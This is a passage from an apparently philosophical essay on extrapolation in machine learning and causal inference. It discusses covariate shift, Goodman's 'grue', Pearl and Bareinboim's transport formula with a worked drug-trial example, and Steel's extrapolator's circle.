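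But this reply works for every possible change. If the line stopped at 90 degrees, reversed or jumped to a random angle, some function of the patient and the year would describe that too. One could also add an input that records only whether a case comes from training or deployment. Every change in distribution would then count as covariate shift, including label shift, which was Freiesleben and Grote's example of robustness without a fixed P(Y|X). The reply defends their premise about extrapolation but contradicts their conclusion that robustness to changed distributions covers more than extrapolation does.

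Corfield points out that such a tag can also make learning impossible. If an algorithm treats cases with different tags as far apart, it can't use the training cases to predict anything about deployment.

Time is an informative input if the developer has a reason to think the relationship depends on it in a particular way. The data alone can't supply that reason, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first observed later will be blue.

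Goodman's answer was that "green" is established in our language because people have successfully projected it in the past. Corfield puts more weight on what we know about minerals and light, which gives us no reason to connect an emerald's colour with the date someone first sees it. We do know that the colour of leaves depends on the time of year, so someone who has seen only green leaves this year, from May to July, won't expect green ones in November.

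Whether a model has to extrapolate also depends on how one records time. If the input is the calendar date, next November is outside the training data. If it is the day of the year and the records cover several years, next November is within the support, and the model can use past Novembers to predict it, assuming that seasons repeat. Similarly, the name of hospital C is useless to a model if it never occurred in training, but a record of whether the hospital's staff put stickers on the files of ill patients or healthy ones could be very useful if other hospitals with each practice were in the training data.

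Cai and colleagues' results on the portraits suggest how much a specific assumption can help. A model that ignored dates had an error of 13.8%. A version of their method in which a small network could turn the date into any matrix F_t had an error of 11.5%, and the version with F_t = exp(tW) had an error of 9.3%, so restricting how the model could use the date helped about as much as including the date. The choice of restriction matters, though, since a third version, which computed each matrix from the previous one, only reduced the error to 12.9%.

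### Carrying a causal effect to another population

In medicine and the social sciences, extrapolation often means using a causal effect found in one population to draw conclusions about another. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 50% in severe ones. Half of the participants have severe cases, so the average effect is 15 percentage points. In a city where 80% of cases are severe, the average effect should be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 points.

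Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when such calculations are valid. The simplest transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

In the formula, x is whether a patient gets the drug, z is the severity of the case, and the asterisk marks the target population, which here is the city. The formula assumes that patients with the same severity have the same chance of recovery under each treatment in the trial and in the city, so anything else that affects recovery must be equally common among these patients in both places. It also assumes that the trial is sound, that every severity found in the city occurs in the trial, and that the drug does not affect severity, which is why researchers measure severity before treatment.

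The formula does not require P(Y|X) to stay fixed. Suppose doctors in the city already give the drug to all severe cases and to no mild ones. Then 50% of patients who take the drug recover, compared with 80% of those who don't. In the trial, the figures were 70% and 55%. If the drug is the only input, P(Y|X) has changed so much that the drug looks harmful, although its effect in the city is to raise the recovery rate by 18 points.

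Adding severity to the inputs makes the relationship fixed again. But if the city's doctors decide who gets the drug partly by how frail patients look, and nobody records this, P(Y|X) differs from the trial even among patients with the same severity. Adding other recorded inputs can't remove the difference. The formula still gives the right effect if frailty is as common at each severity in the city as in the trial, because it depends on how patients respond when they are assigned the drug, not on how doctors choose who takes it.

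Researchers extrapolate to a target population because they can't study it directly. To justify doing so, they need to know that the target is similar enough for cause and effect to work the same way there, but if they knew that much about it, they might not need to extrapolate. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

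One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that two settings are similar unless there is evidence that they differ. As Trott notes, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they also have the least evidence of differences.

Steel prefers comparative process tracing, in which researchers break a causal process into stages and compare only the stages where important differences are likely. Comparing one later stage can be enough if every earlier difference would show up there. For example, aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers found that the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better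 model for humans.

This escapes the circle, because studying how the body processes a poison is much easier than counting the cancers it causes. However, some of the evidence compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and Trott points out that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells in a dish.

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi argued in 2019 that economists' methods for adjusting effects to a new population still face the circle, because researchers would need to know so much about the target to support the methods' assumptions that they could work out the effect from the target alone. In the drug example, researchers can easily find out how many of the city's cases are severe. They would have much more trouble showing that the drug adds 20 points for severe cases there too, and a trial that showed it would make the calculation unnecessary.

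Khosrowi also doubts that process tracing helps economists much. It may show that something is a cause in the target population, but policymakers usually need to know how large the effect will be. The aflatoxin case supports him: the comparison shows that rats are a better guide than mice, but not how many people a given dose would harm. His criticism is weaker where researchers have other grounds for the assumption, such as a good understanding of the drug or similar effects in many earlier trials. Even without a new trial, those grounds can make it likely, though not certain, that the next population is the same.

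A correct estimate can also fail because the policy changes the relationship that the estimate relied on. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, even the poorest villagers earned more. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, and found it better to rent machines than to hire workers. Wages fell, and the customs that had tied rich and poor villagers together broke down.

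Freiesleben and Grote accept that this research is closer to their notion of robustness, because interventions change distributions and one can describe any change in distribution as an intervention. They still treat it as a different framework. In their view, it depends on causal assumptions about how the target relates to the original system, whereas their account makes assumptions only about the deployment distribution.

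This contrast is less sharp than it seems. Their definition of robustness is itself causal, and anyone who assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in deployment as in training is also assuming something about how two populations are related. A developer who relies on that assumption faces a version of Steel's circle too, because checking it requires deployment labels, and with enough of those the developer could train a new model instead.

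A better reason to keep the two kinds of extrapolation apart is that they answer different questions. A prediction about a patient who took the drug can be checked against that patient's outcome. The drug's effect is the difference between what happens to patients with the drug and what would have happened to the same patients without it, and no label records both. A model could predict exactly that 50% of the city's treated patients and 80% of its untreated patients recover, but anyone who took the difference to be the drug's effect would conclude that the drug does harm.
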